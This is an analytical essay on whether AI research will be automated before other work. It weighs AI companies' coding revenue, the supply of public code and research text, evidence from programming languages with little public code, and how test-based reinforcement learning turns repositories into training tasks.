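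Aschenbrenner agrees that computing power is probably the most important limit, but thinks automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of it. They could test ideas on small models, predict results without running the experiment, and check their code carefully enough that they rarely wasted a run. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He says his friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet a much smaller number of company researchers produce most of the advances in leading models, perhaps because the academics lack chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics were working on other problems and didn't know the companies' methods. That may be true, but a lack of chips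 could still be part of the explanation.

Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce a runaway acceleration if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. The evidence on ideas is more favourable to automating research first. Ideas become harder to find as a field advances, but estimates from three areas of AI research suggest that a fully automated workforce would improve fast enough to more than offset this. Without other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. In that case m would keep growing after the company's investment, and the break-even calculation would understate the benefit.

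Economic models of automation generally predict slower gains. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, and find that output in 2040 is only 4 per cent higher than it would have been without the resulting acceleration. People still perform some of the tasks, which limits how much automating the others can raise output. This counts against a large m, but also against Barnett and Erdil's own expectation that broad automation will greatly accelerate growth.

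Later evidence has weakened one of Barnett and Erdil's arguments. They wrote in 2025 that AI coding tools had helped research only marginally. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before late 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites METR's assessment in explaining a change of mind, and now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If the doubling applied equally to bookkeeping, the break-even point would be two years, but bookkeeping might speed up less because much of the work is not well specified.

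Erdil and Kokotajlo, who each helped write one of the two opposing accounts, debated in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 per cent, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even Erdil's figure could justify a large investment in automated research, because a company might accept that its own speed-up would probably disappoint rather than take a one-in-five chance that a rival would get an enormous one.

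### Whether investors would wait

The break-even calculation includes time but not income. In the four-year example, the company that automates research first has no bookkeeping product for three years. The company that starts with bookkeeping finishes a year later, but it might sell a half-finished version after two years. Investors who need some income by then would prefer the slower plan. Larger speed-ups don't remove this problem, because the company still earns nothing from bookkeeping during the research year.

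In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain deals with the problem by selling older or cheaper models while using the newest ones itself. The scenario gives it $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $40 billion of computing costs, so it still depends on investors. A real company can also earn money from its work on automating research before that work is complete. A coding agent that helps its own researchers is useful to other programmers too, and if enough of them pay for it, investors can get a return much sooner.

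## How much does coding earn, and does the money steer training?

Businesses were paying for AI coding tools at a rate of about $34 billion a year by September 2026, according to *2026* (2026), a yearly market report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. That money gives developers a reason to make their models better at coding, but the sales could also be a result of the models already being good at it.

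### From Copilot to coding agents

The market began in 2021, when Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub introduced Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, followed in 2023 and could make changes across a whole project. Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released its agent, Codex, that May. These agents work through many steps, so a single request can use far more computing power, and cost far more, than a suggested line.

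Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion of run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) within six months of its full launch in mid-2025. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion, about 18 per cent of Anthropic's total run-rate of $14 billion that month. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue was probably higher, because coding products such as Cursor also pay Anthropic to use Claude, and those payments aren't counted as Claude Code revenue.

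Anthropic's S-1 gives more detail about customers than about coding. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September 30, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. These figures don't separate programmers from other users. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the same filing that people who use Anthropic's plan for large organisations for non-coding work spend less than $75 a month on average.

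By October 31, Anthropic's total revenue run-rate had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Claude Code's February figure of $2.5 billion can't be compared with that total, because Claude Code kept growing after February. Run-rates also depend heavily on which period a company annualizes. Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year, which is $13 billion less than the end-of-October figure.

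### Where the $34 billion comes from

Menlo based its figure on a survey and its own bottom-up analysis of the market (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers between September 8 and 26, 2026 (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Together, they oversaw more than $4 billion of AI spending (Rojas, 2026). Since that is a small fraction of the market Menlo describes, most of the estimate must come from extrapolation.

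Menlo published the report and presumably paid for the survey. The report discloses that Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, so Menlo gains if other investors believe the market for coding agents is large. The $34 billion is an annualised rate, so businesses spent less than that on coding tools during 2026. The report describes the market as global, although everyone surveyed was in the United States.

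The report gives growth multiples for most categories, and these imply the approximate figures for 2025 below.

| Menlo's estimates of business spending, annualised | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | $1 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Other coding products, such as Cursor | $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| All coding | $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion |
| Chatbots and office assistants | $8.3 billion | $25.0 billion |
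| All AI applications | $19 billion | $77.3 billion |

Coding's share of application spending rose from under a quarter to 44 per cent, and coding accounted for about half of the growth. More than three-quarters of the new coding money went to the two agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. In 2025, most of the coding money still went to independent firms such as Cursor.

These estimates are rough. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* notes that Menlo first put total business spending on generative AI in 2025 at $37 billion, but Menlo's 2026 report gives $33 billion for the same year. The research firms IDC and Gartner arrived at $307 billion and almost $1.5 trillion for 2025, because each counts different things as AI spending. Even an error of 50 per cent would leave coding several times larger than a year earlier.

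Estimates from outside the investment business are consistent with this but don't isolate coding. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter essay published by Epoch AI, estimates that the combined run-rate of Anthropic and OpenAI was $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That total includes consumer subscriptions and all other products, whereas Menlo's $24 billion covers only what businesses paid for two coding agents a month later, so dividing one by the other wouldn't reliably give coding's share of revenue.

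### Why programmers bought first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed coding's lead on the podcast Cheeky Pint in mid-2025, when the company's revenue run-rate was between $4 billion and $5 billion. He acknowledged that Anthropic had focused on coding and that its models were good at it, but he thought the biggest cause of the growth was that programmers, who are socially and technically close to the people who build AI, adopt new tools quickly. A bank with 100,000 employees may take years to change how it works, even if its chief executive understands AI's potential.

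Programmers can also decide more easily whether to use AI. Their work is already text, which models read and write well. They can judge the output themselves by running it, and one programmer can try an agent on a small project without the rest of the company changing anything. By contrast, a bank that wants AI to assess loan applications will probably have to consult its lawyers before the first trial.

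Another explanation is that companies buy AI where they can measure the benefit. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* makes this argument using Menlo's original figures for 2025, when businesses spent $4 billion on AI for coding, $730 million for IT operations and $660 million for marketing. But SaaStr's own examples weaken the argument. Customer service departments know how long they take to resolve a complaint, and recruiters know how long they take to fill a job, yet businesses spent only $630 million on AI for customer service.

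If fast adoption explains much of the gap in sales, sales exaggerate the gap in ability. Amodei said that in every field models could already do much more than companies were using them for. At the drug company Novo Nordisk, he said, writing up a clinical trial normally took about nine weeks. Claude produced the report in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is a partial test of Amodei's account. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026, and according to its S-1, early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same age. Office workers evidently adopt agents faster than his account suggests. The comparison favours Cowork, however, because Anthropic had many more customers in January 2026 than when it first released Claude Code in February 2025, and many of them had already bought Claude Code. The comparison also measures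 adoption rather than spending.

### How revenue could change what models learn

The first way revenue could affect AI's abilities is by paying for computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI.

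Investors as well as customers pay for this loop. In Amodei's invented example, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $200 million the next year, when the company also spends $1 billion training a successor. The first model makes a profit, but its sales cover only a fifth of the cost of the second. Investors supply the rest, and are more willing to when the last model has sold well. Anthropic's accounts fit this description. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026, so customers' cash mattered less to its current spending than the growth those customers represented.

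But developers can use the computing power they buy with coding revenue to train models in any skill. Anthropic can use a dollar from a software company to train a model on contracts or medical records. If coding revenue only paid for chips, it would speed up AI progress in general without changing which jobs AI could do first. Coding revenue helps explain why AI could do some jobs before others only if it also influences what developers train their models to do.

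One way the money could steer training is through contact with users. Amodei, asked how Anthropic chooses which products to build itself, said that a company that only supplies models to other firms may find it hard to know "where the model really needs to go". In his view, many models seemed good at coding, but not in the way that mattered to users. When programmers worked mainly through Cursor, Cursor saw most directly which suggestions they accepted and where they gave up. As Claude Code and Codex took over most of the market, their developers could see this themselves. They now learn more about how models fail at programming than about how they fail at tax law.

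Anthropic also can't ignore what its largest group of customers dislikes, because customers can leave. Usage-based sales provided 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of its revenue came without long-term commitments. But its own commitments for computing power last for years and total roughly $900 billion, which is 11 years of revenue even at the October run-rate. EconoTimes reports that about half of this falls due by the end of 2030.

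Cost was one such complaint. Businesses were objecting to their AI bills by June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and an early investor in Anthropic said that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. The timing is consistent with a response to complaints, but Anthropic also had its own reasons to make its models cheaper to run, including its computing bill.

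Benchmarks could have a similar effect. Buyers can't test every model, so they look at published scores. Rojas attributes Anthropic's lead in coding sales partly to years of high rankings on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real bugs in open-source software. Once a team has built its testing and code review around one model, it is reluctant to switch, so an early lead on a benchmark can become a lasting lead in sales. AI developers therefore have a commercial reason to train for whatever the popular tests measure.

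The best evidence that sales influence priorities is that OpenAI and Google turned toward coding in 2026 after Anthropic's gains. Menlo estimates that Google's share of what businesses paid to use language models in their own software fell from 21 to 9 per cent in a year.

Revenue isn't the only influence on what AI developers work on. Amodei said that Anthropic worked on science and medicine more than their immediate profitability warranted. He also said that winning another $200 million from a coding start-up would have taken about a tenth of the effort that Anthropic's defence contract took, and that contract was worth up to the same amount. These remarks flatter the company, and a Pentagon contract may bring benefits besides revenue. Still, they suggest that Anthropic knew coding was the easiest way to make money and chose to put some of its effort elsewhere.

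### Ability before sales

Much of the evidence suggests that sales grew after models became more capable. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, the amount of text processed by AI agents tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Menlo reports that agents overtook human users there in early February, after the release of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Customers used agents more because they had better models, although not all of that traffic was for coding.

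Anthropic's revenue followed a similar pattern. Its run-rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to Futurum Group. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the time of Opus 4.5. Growth then slowed to about 45 per cent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to Anthropic's models being worse in practice than their competitors for a time. He says that users disliked several Opus releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Others blamed the season, since businesses may use less AI in the summer.

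Coding revenue was also too small at first to explain the models' early coding skill. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was $87 million in January 2024. Rojas dates the company's strong results on coding benchmarks to the same year, before Claude Code existed. Investors were then paying for nearly all of the training. They may have done so because they expected coding to become profitable, but in that case someone must already have thought that models would be good at it.

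Sales may still have improved coding ability later. Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by about the time Opus 4.5 came out, and what Anthropic learned from those customers may have improved Opus 4.6. Ability and sales probably reinforced each other from 2025 onward. That would explain why coding's lead grew, but something else must have started it, such as the supply of code, the ease of checking it, or a decision by developers to work on coding before it made money.

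Comparing kinds of code would make it easier to tell whether revenue steers training or mainly follows ability. Businesses buy a great deal of help with websites and company databases and much less with climate simulations, though a program can check many results in both. If revenue steers training, models should have improved faster at the kinds of code customers buy most, even after allowing for differences in the amount of public code. If revenue mainly follows ability, the difference should be small.

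### What the customers want

Most of the customers are paying for things like booking systems and sales reports, not AI research. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

These customers and AI researchers both need an agent that can navigate a large existing codebase, work for hours without supervision, and notice when it has broken something. Improving these skills for customers therefore helps AI research too, even if nobody intended it. The customers' money gives developers much less reason to improve how an agent chooses hypotheses or interprets a strange training curve. Revenue alone would therefore favour the early automation of research engineering more than of research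 as a whole.

Commercial pressure could even steer training away from AI research skills. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that economics will drive innovation at Anthropic more than new functions will, and notes that some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code because it can become expensive. A business with thousands of routine code changes may prefer a model that makes them at half the price to one that can also design a new training method. An AI company would value the second model for its own staff, but it would have to cover the extra cost itself.

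### Saturation, or a move to office work

Coding revenue has grown too fast for the trend to continue for long. Another 7.7-fold rise would take Menlo's estimate to about $260 billion within a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that Anthropic warns in its filings that its growth may slow sharply. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024, a surge that You and Bye compare to this one. Growth in demand for coding agents could slow in the same way once most willing buyers have them.

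That point may still be some way off. Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about two in ten organisations were using coding agents on a large scale, though the share was 31 per cent among those with more than $1 billion in revenue. Disappointed customers are a more immediate threat to AI developers than a shortage of customers. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, cited by Axios, 40 per cent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. Sam Altman called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

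Slower growth in coding would give developers a reason to look for the next market, and they have already begun looking. In September 2026 Anthropic started to merge Cowork with its ordinary chatbot, so that users can go from asking a question to handing over a long task. Menlo estimates that businesses already spend $25 billion a year on chatbots and office assistants. Amodei regarded code as an early sign of what would happen in other fields, because it was on "the same exponential" but moving faster.

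If revenue has steered training toward coding, it should now steer more training toward office work, which has far more potential customers. Coding's lead would then shrink as AI companies learned from accountants' complaints as they had from programmers'. Once customer demand had shifted, a company would keep putting extra effort into automated research only if it wanted that research for its own sake.

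## How much code and research text is there to learn from?

Programmers had published an enormous amount of code before anyone sold a coding agent, so the supply of code, unlike revenue from coding, could explain an early lead in coding. The largest open collection contains about 4.9 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. AI researchers have published far less text about their work, and they leave out many of their failures.

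### Public code

Much of the world's public code is on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects, called repositories. It hosted 630 million of them in October 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025). In the year to September 30, 2026, people and AI agents saved 34.3 billion sets of changes there, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Rojas (2026) takes these figures from GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. But EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the totals generally include private repositories, which outsiders can't train on. GitHub counted 2.5 billion contributions to public open-source projects.

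The amount of code left after collection and cleaning is a better measure of the supply. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, copied 224 million public repositories in the summer of 2025 to build a dataset called *The Stack v3*. Removing near-duplicates, machine-generated files and large blocks of data reduced the collection from 113.7 terabytes to 15.9. The remaining 4.9 trillion tokens come from 173 million repositories and cover 713 programming languages.

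The previous version of the dataset, with code up to 2023, had about 550 billion training tokens by Hugging Face's count. BigCode, the research collaboration that built that version, gives about 900 billion on its original page for *The Stack v2*. The training set therefore grew between five and nine times, while the raw collection grew by only two-thirds. Most of the increase must come from changes in how the dataset's developers collected, filtered and counted code.

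Stricter filtering leaves much less code. *UltraData-Code* (2026) filtered The Stack v3 further, selecting well-written files that contain algorithms in 11 languages. It kept about a quarter of the Python files and 8 per cent of the files in PHP, a language for websites, for a total of about 245 billion tokens across all 11 languages. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining, used two filtered collections of real code, with 187 billion and 220 billion tokens. The supply of good public code could be a few hundred billion tokens or several trillion, depending on what counts as good.

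### Papers, reviews and notebooks

AI researchers also publish an unusual amount. They post most papers online for free, often with the code. Some conferences, such as ICLR, publish the peer reviews too, including those of papers they reject. On Kaggle, a site that runs data-science competitions, entrants share notebooks that mix code with explanations of what they tried. BigCode trained StarCoder2, an open coding model, partly on Kaggle notebooks and research papers, according to Hugging Face.

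There is still far less research text than code. Even a million machine-learning papers of 15,000 tokens each would come to only 15 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of The Stack v3. Developers can train a model on the papers several times, and it probably learns more about research from one good paper than from the code for a thousand shopping websites. But the public record has many more examples of how to write a program than of how to choose an experiment.

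Some of the code is about AI. Heise online reports that six of the ten most active open-source projects in 2025 were AI tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Ollama, which runs models on a personal computer. The main software libraries for training neural networks are also public. A model trained on public code can therefore learn a good deal of research engineering along with ordinary programming.

### Records of work in progress

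A repository can show how people did the work as well as what they produced. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes when a date is missing. A programmer writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to change the project. A reviewer points out that the fix fails for leap years. The programmer corrects it and adds a test, the project's tests pass, and the reviewer accepts the change. GitHub records these steps in order and links the report, the discussion and the code.

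A model that learns to predict such a record has to predict the fix from the complaint and the correction from the reviewer's objection, which is close to what a programmer does. A model that saw only the finished calendar program could learn what good code looks like, but it would get much less practice at turning a vague complaint into a working change. Developers can also reuse the tests later to turn old bugs into scored exercises.

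However, The Stack v3 contains one snapshot of each repository, without the history, bug reports or pull requests, so most of it is not this kind of record. Many repositories would have little history to add. The first examples on the dataset's page are a trainee's weekend project, a practice navigation bar and a survey about music, and none has any stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") or open bug reports.

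Developers can collect the discussions separately. *OctoLong* (2026), which trained models to handle long stretches of code, used about 2.3 million samples of bug reports and pull-request discussions from GitHub. These samples still leave out whatever a programmer tried and deleted before saving anything.

### Law and accounting

Lawyers produce a great deal of public text, but most of it is finished documents. Courts publish judgments, governments publish statutes, and companies listed in the United States must file their most important contracts. The drafts, the client's instructions and the advice about which risks to accept usually stay confidential. A model trained on thousands of commercial leases might therefore never learn why a tenant's lawyer gave up a clause during negotiations.

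Accountants publish even less of their work. Anthropic's filing for its share sale gives revenue for the first half of 2026, but not the invoices or the emails about which month to record a payment in. Auditors' working papers are also private. A US regulator released one of the few large public collections of office email, about half a million messages from the energy company Enron, after the company collapsed.

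Some code is private too. *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a dataset of industrial code, notes that the earlier datasets it reviews draw exclusively on public open-source projects, which leaves out code such as a bank's payment system. But the bank's programmers use the same languages, many of the same libraries and much the same process as open-source programmers, so a model can learn most of their craft from public examples. Accountants' private ledgers have no public counterpart on a similar scale. AI developers would have to buy such records or pay accountants to create them, whereas they got their examples of programming almost for free.

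### Programming languages with little public code

Comparing common and rare programming languages is a better test of how much data matters than comparing programming with accounting, because those two fields differ in too many other ways. Researchers can set the same task in each language and check the answer in the same way, while the amount of public code varies. MultiPL-E, published by Federico Cassano and colleagues in 2023, made this comparison possible by translating two collections of short Python exercises and their tests into 18 other languages. Later versions cover more languages.

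*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on 509 of these exercises and 227 harder ones, all set in nine languages. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, were so new that the models could have been trained on very little code in them. Each model attempted every exercise ten times in every language. On average, the models solved 79 per cent in Python and Java, 62 per cent in five less common languages, and 9 per cent in Gleam and MoonBit. The differences between languages were larger on the harder exercises.

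| Language | Public repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o, harder exercises | o3-mini, harder exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

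More data matters most when a language has hardly any. Python has almost a thousand times as many repositories as Racket, yet o3-mini solved about half of the harder exercises in Racket. In the two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, it solved almost none. The gap in training data is even larger than the table suggests, because only 560 Gleam and 7 MoonBit repositories existed before March 2024, and the training data for OpenAI's two models ended in October 2023. *CangjieBench* (2026), which tests models on another new language, adds that languages such as Lua and R have long histories and still appear in modern training data. They are less common than Python, but the training data includes plenty of both.

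Models did better in Lua than in R in most of these tests, although R has nearly twice as many repositories, so the number of repositories doesn't fully explain performance. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's resemblance to Python may help. If so, training on a well-known language can improve a model's performance in similar ones. Models might likewise do better in a profession with few public records if it resembles a well-documented one.

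Better reasoning doesn't always make up for a shortage of code to learn from. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in Haskell but no higher in Gleam. Grammar errors caused about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the new languages and up to 90 per cent of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the better-known languages, they usually accounted for less than a tenth of failures. The models may well have been able to work out solutions but unable to write them correctly in the new languages.

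Giagnorio and colleagues then changed the data while keeping the models the same, which gives stronger evidence than comparing languages. They continued pretraining two open models on 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit. Scores on the harder exercises rose to about 15 per cent, whereas none of the four original models had scored much above 1 per cent. Restoring the models' ability to follow instructions, which this extra training doesn't teach, brought the scores above 25 per cent. The Stack v3 has more than 170,000 times as many tokens as the Gleam collection, so a comparatively small collection of good examples can reduce a shortage of data.

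Examples also helped slightly more than explanations. A model made 15 per cent fewer grammatical errors when given five worked solutions, and 9 per cent fewer when given relevant passages from the language's manual. This small difference fits the idea that explanations of a job, such as accounting textbooks, are a poor substitute for examples of the work, such as ledgers.

### Whether stronger models have closed the gap

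*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on languages that hardly anybody uses for real work, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no more than 11 per cent in any of the five rare languages, even when given the manual and several chances to correct their errors. Giving the models three worked examples raised the average by less than one percentage point.

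Scarce data can't be the only reason models do poorly in these languages. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, so they would be hard even for a model trained on a lot of code written in them. Models also did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged repositories on GitHub, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. Gleam is a fairer test of the effect of data supply because its designers wanted people to use it.

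A few months later the best agents had nearly closed the gap. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six agents tasks in four of the same languages, but let them edit files and run their programs, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 per cent of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 87 per cent, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, 11 per cent. The same version of GPT-5.4 had solved 2.5 per cent of the problems in Brainfuck when it had only one attempt at each.

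The strongest agents often avoided writing in the rare language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they wrote Python programs that generated the required code, then ran the results and fixed the Python. Their success still depended on abundant data about Python. In an earlier trial on the *EsoLang-Bench* website, the agent Codex could also run its code but solved only 13.8 per cent of the Brainfuck problems, which suggests that running the code was not enough by itself.

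Stronger models can work around a shortage of data if they can restate the problem in familiar terms and check whether the answer works. AI research often allows this because an agent can try an unfamiliar training method and look at the score, whereas it can't test a contract by running it.

### What AI companies keep to themselves

Public data is weakest on the parts of AI research that differ most from ordinary programming. Researchers have little reason to write up ideas that didn't work, and journals and conferences have little interest in publishing them, so papers mostly describe ideas that succeeded. A model trained on those papers has little from which to learn how often plausible ideas fail, or how an experienced researcher recognises after two days that an experiment isn't worth finishing.

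Little has also been published about large training runs, which engineers keep going partly with improvised repairs. Meta published the logbook of one such run, for its OPT-175B model, in 2022, but few companies have done the same. Companies also keep their best methods secret. Hugging Face observes that developers train most coding models on data they never release, so outsiders can't even find out what the data contains.

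The companies have these records themselves. Software for managing experiments typically saves the settings, code version and scores of every run, whether or not it succeeded. Researchers discuss the results in messages and decide what to try next. A company could train a model to predict an experiment's outcome from its plan, then check the predictions against thousands of old runs. Chan and colleagues cite the companies' "unmatched data" on their own work as a reason to expect early automation, and these records are the most concrete example of that data.

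A university or a rival company couldn't do the same, because it doesn't have the records. The company that has them has no such records of other industries, so its private data helps automate AI research in particular, whereas public code helps with all kinds of programming.

This advantage has limits. A company may have tens of thousands of small experiments to learn from but only a handful of its largest runs, and staff don't write down every reason for a decision. A model trained on the company's secrets might also reveal them to customers, so the company would have to keep that model for its own staff. Google has reportedly trained models on its own code, which shows that a developer will use private records, but code is easier to use than a record of why a team abandoned an idea.

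### Duplicates, licences and code written by AI

Much public code is duplicated. *The Stack* (Kocetkov et al., 2023) reports that of the 51.76 billion files BigCode downloaded for the first version of its dataset, only 5.28 billion were distinct. It also found that removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies improved the resulting models in every experiment. Repetition wastes computing power and, as *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes, makes a model more likely to memorise passages.

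Licences reduce the supply further for developers who respect them, and stricter rules leave less code to train on. Hugging Face left out files with restrictive licences but kept files with no licence, whose authors haven't given anyone explicit permission to reuse them. *Common Corpus* (2025) kept only permissively licensed code from the first two versions of The Stack, which came to 283 billion tokens.

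Developers may also run short of new text. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028. Code seems to be an exception, since activity on GitHub nearly tripled in a year. But agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 per cent of pull requests there in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. Those figures include only the agents GitHub detected. A growing share of new code therefore comes from models like the ones that will train on it.

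Code written by a model adds little training value if it only repeats what the model has already learned. It can add something when a person or a test has rejected the bad attempts, because the remaining code contains information about what works. A merged pull request has usually passed some such check, although GitHub's figures measure activity, not quality. Developers also generate code specifically for training. The training data for *daVinci-LLM* included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic code, or 5 per cent of the total from these code collections.

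Chan and colleagues say that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on reinforcement learning, so the supply of human examples matters less than it did, provided the model has seen enough to succeed occasionally. A model that almost never writes valid Gleam would have to fail many times before it had generated a useful number of working examples, so even a few million tokens of human code are very valuable at the start.

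If the public record has too few failed experiments, AI agents can run experiments themselves and produce real failures to learn from, which most professions can't do. Agents can repeat small experiments thousands of times because each one uses little compute. The largest training runs use too much compute for that, so the companies' private records of them will remain scarce and valuable.

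## Why does it matter that code can be checked automatically?

A developer that has run short of good human examples can still improve a model by letting it practise, as long as there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. For code, a computer can often tell them apart by running tests, so a model can make millions of attempts at programming tasks and learn from the results without anyone reading its work.

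### How a model learns from a score

Suppose a developer wants a model to practise repairs like the one to the calendar program that crashed when a date was missing. The training software has the model attempt one such repair eight times, then runs the project's tests on each version. Two pass and get a reward of 1, and the other six fail and get 0.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each attempt with the others in its group. The mean reward here is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

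- passing attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- failing attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

These numbers determine how much more likely the software makes the steps in the two passing attempts, and how much less likely it makes the steps in the six failing ones. The software can't identify which steps mattered, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt also becomes slightly more likely. Over many tasks, these effects tend to cancel out because detours also occur in failing attempts, whereas a useful habit, such as reproducing the crash before editing anything, occurs more often in passing ones.

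A rare success counts for more. If only one attempt in eight passed, its advantage would be +2.65. But if all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so tasks have to be within the model's reach. When a model solves a task 2 per cent of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for a group of 64. Harder tasks therefore need larger groups, which take more computing power.

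The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, describes training of this kind on a large scale. The company used about 10,500 chips to generate more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. At five minutes per attempt, one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to grade them all. The model reliably solved roughly 10 per cent of its competition programming problems at the start and 70 per cent by the end. It had trained on those same problems, so the rise shows that the training worked but overstates how much the model improved on new ones.

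### How a repository becomes a training environment

To turn the calendar fix into a training task, a developer restores the project to its state just before the fix and hides the tests that the fix made pass. The model is given the old code and the user's complaint, and submits a change. A program then runs the tests. The model succeeds only if the hidden tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

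The developer also has to check the task by confirming that the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's own fix. Getting the old code to run is often the hardest part, because it may need particular versions of dozens of other programs. Developers now give much of this work to coding agents.

Most public code changes never become tasks. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 33.3 million GitHub pull requests and ended with 807,693 working environments, about 2.4 per cent. They discarded changes that came without tests or touched too many files. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) applied stricter checks and kept 32,079 of about 580,000 candidates. They ran each task's tests three times to exclude any that gave inconsistent results, and had three language models judge whether the problem description was clear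 enough to act on. They also released more than 120,000 further tasks with setup instructions.

A cheaper way to make tasks is to start with a working program and break it. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite functions badly, used a program to make changes such as deleting a loop, and undid old fixes. They kept a change only if it made at least one test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, or less than three cents each, plus about 20 hours of one researcher's time. *Change2Task* (2026) cites a much more expensive collection of 45,320 environments, which cost about $891,000, or $20 each. Even $20 is a tenth of the lowest price that Barber and Denain's interviewees usually mentioned for a purchased task.

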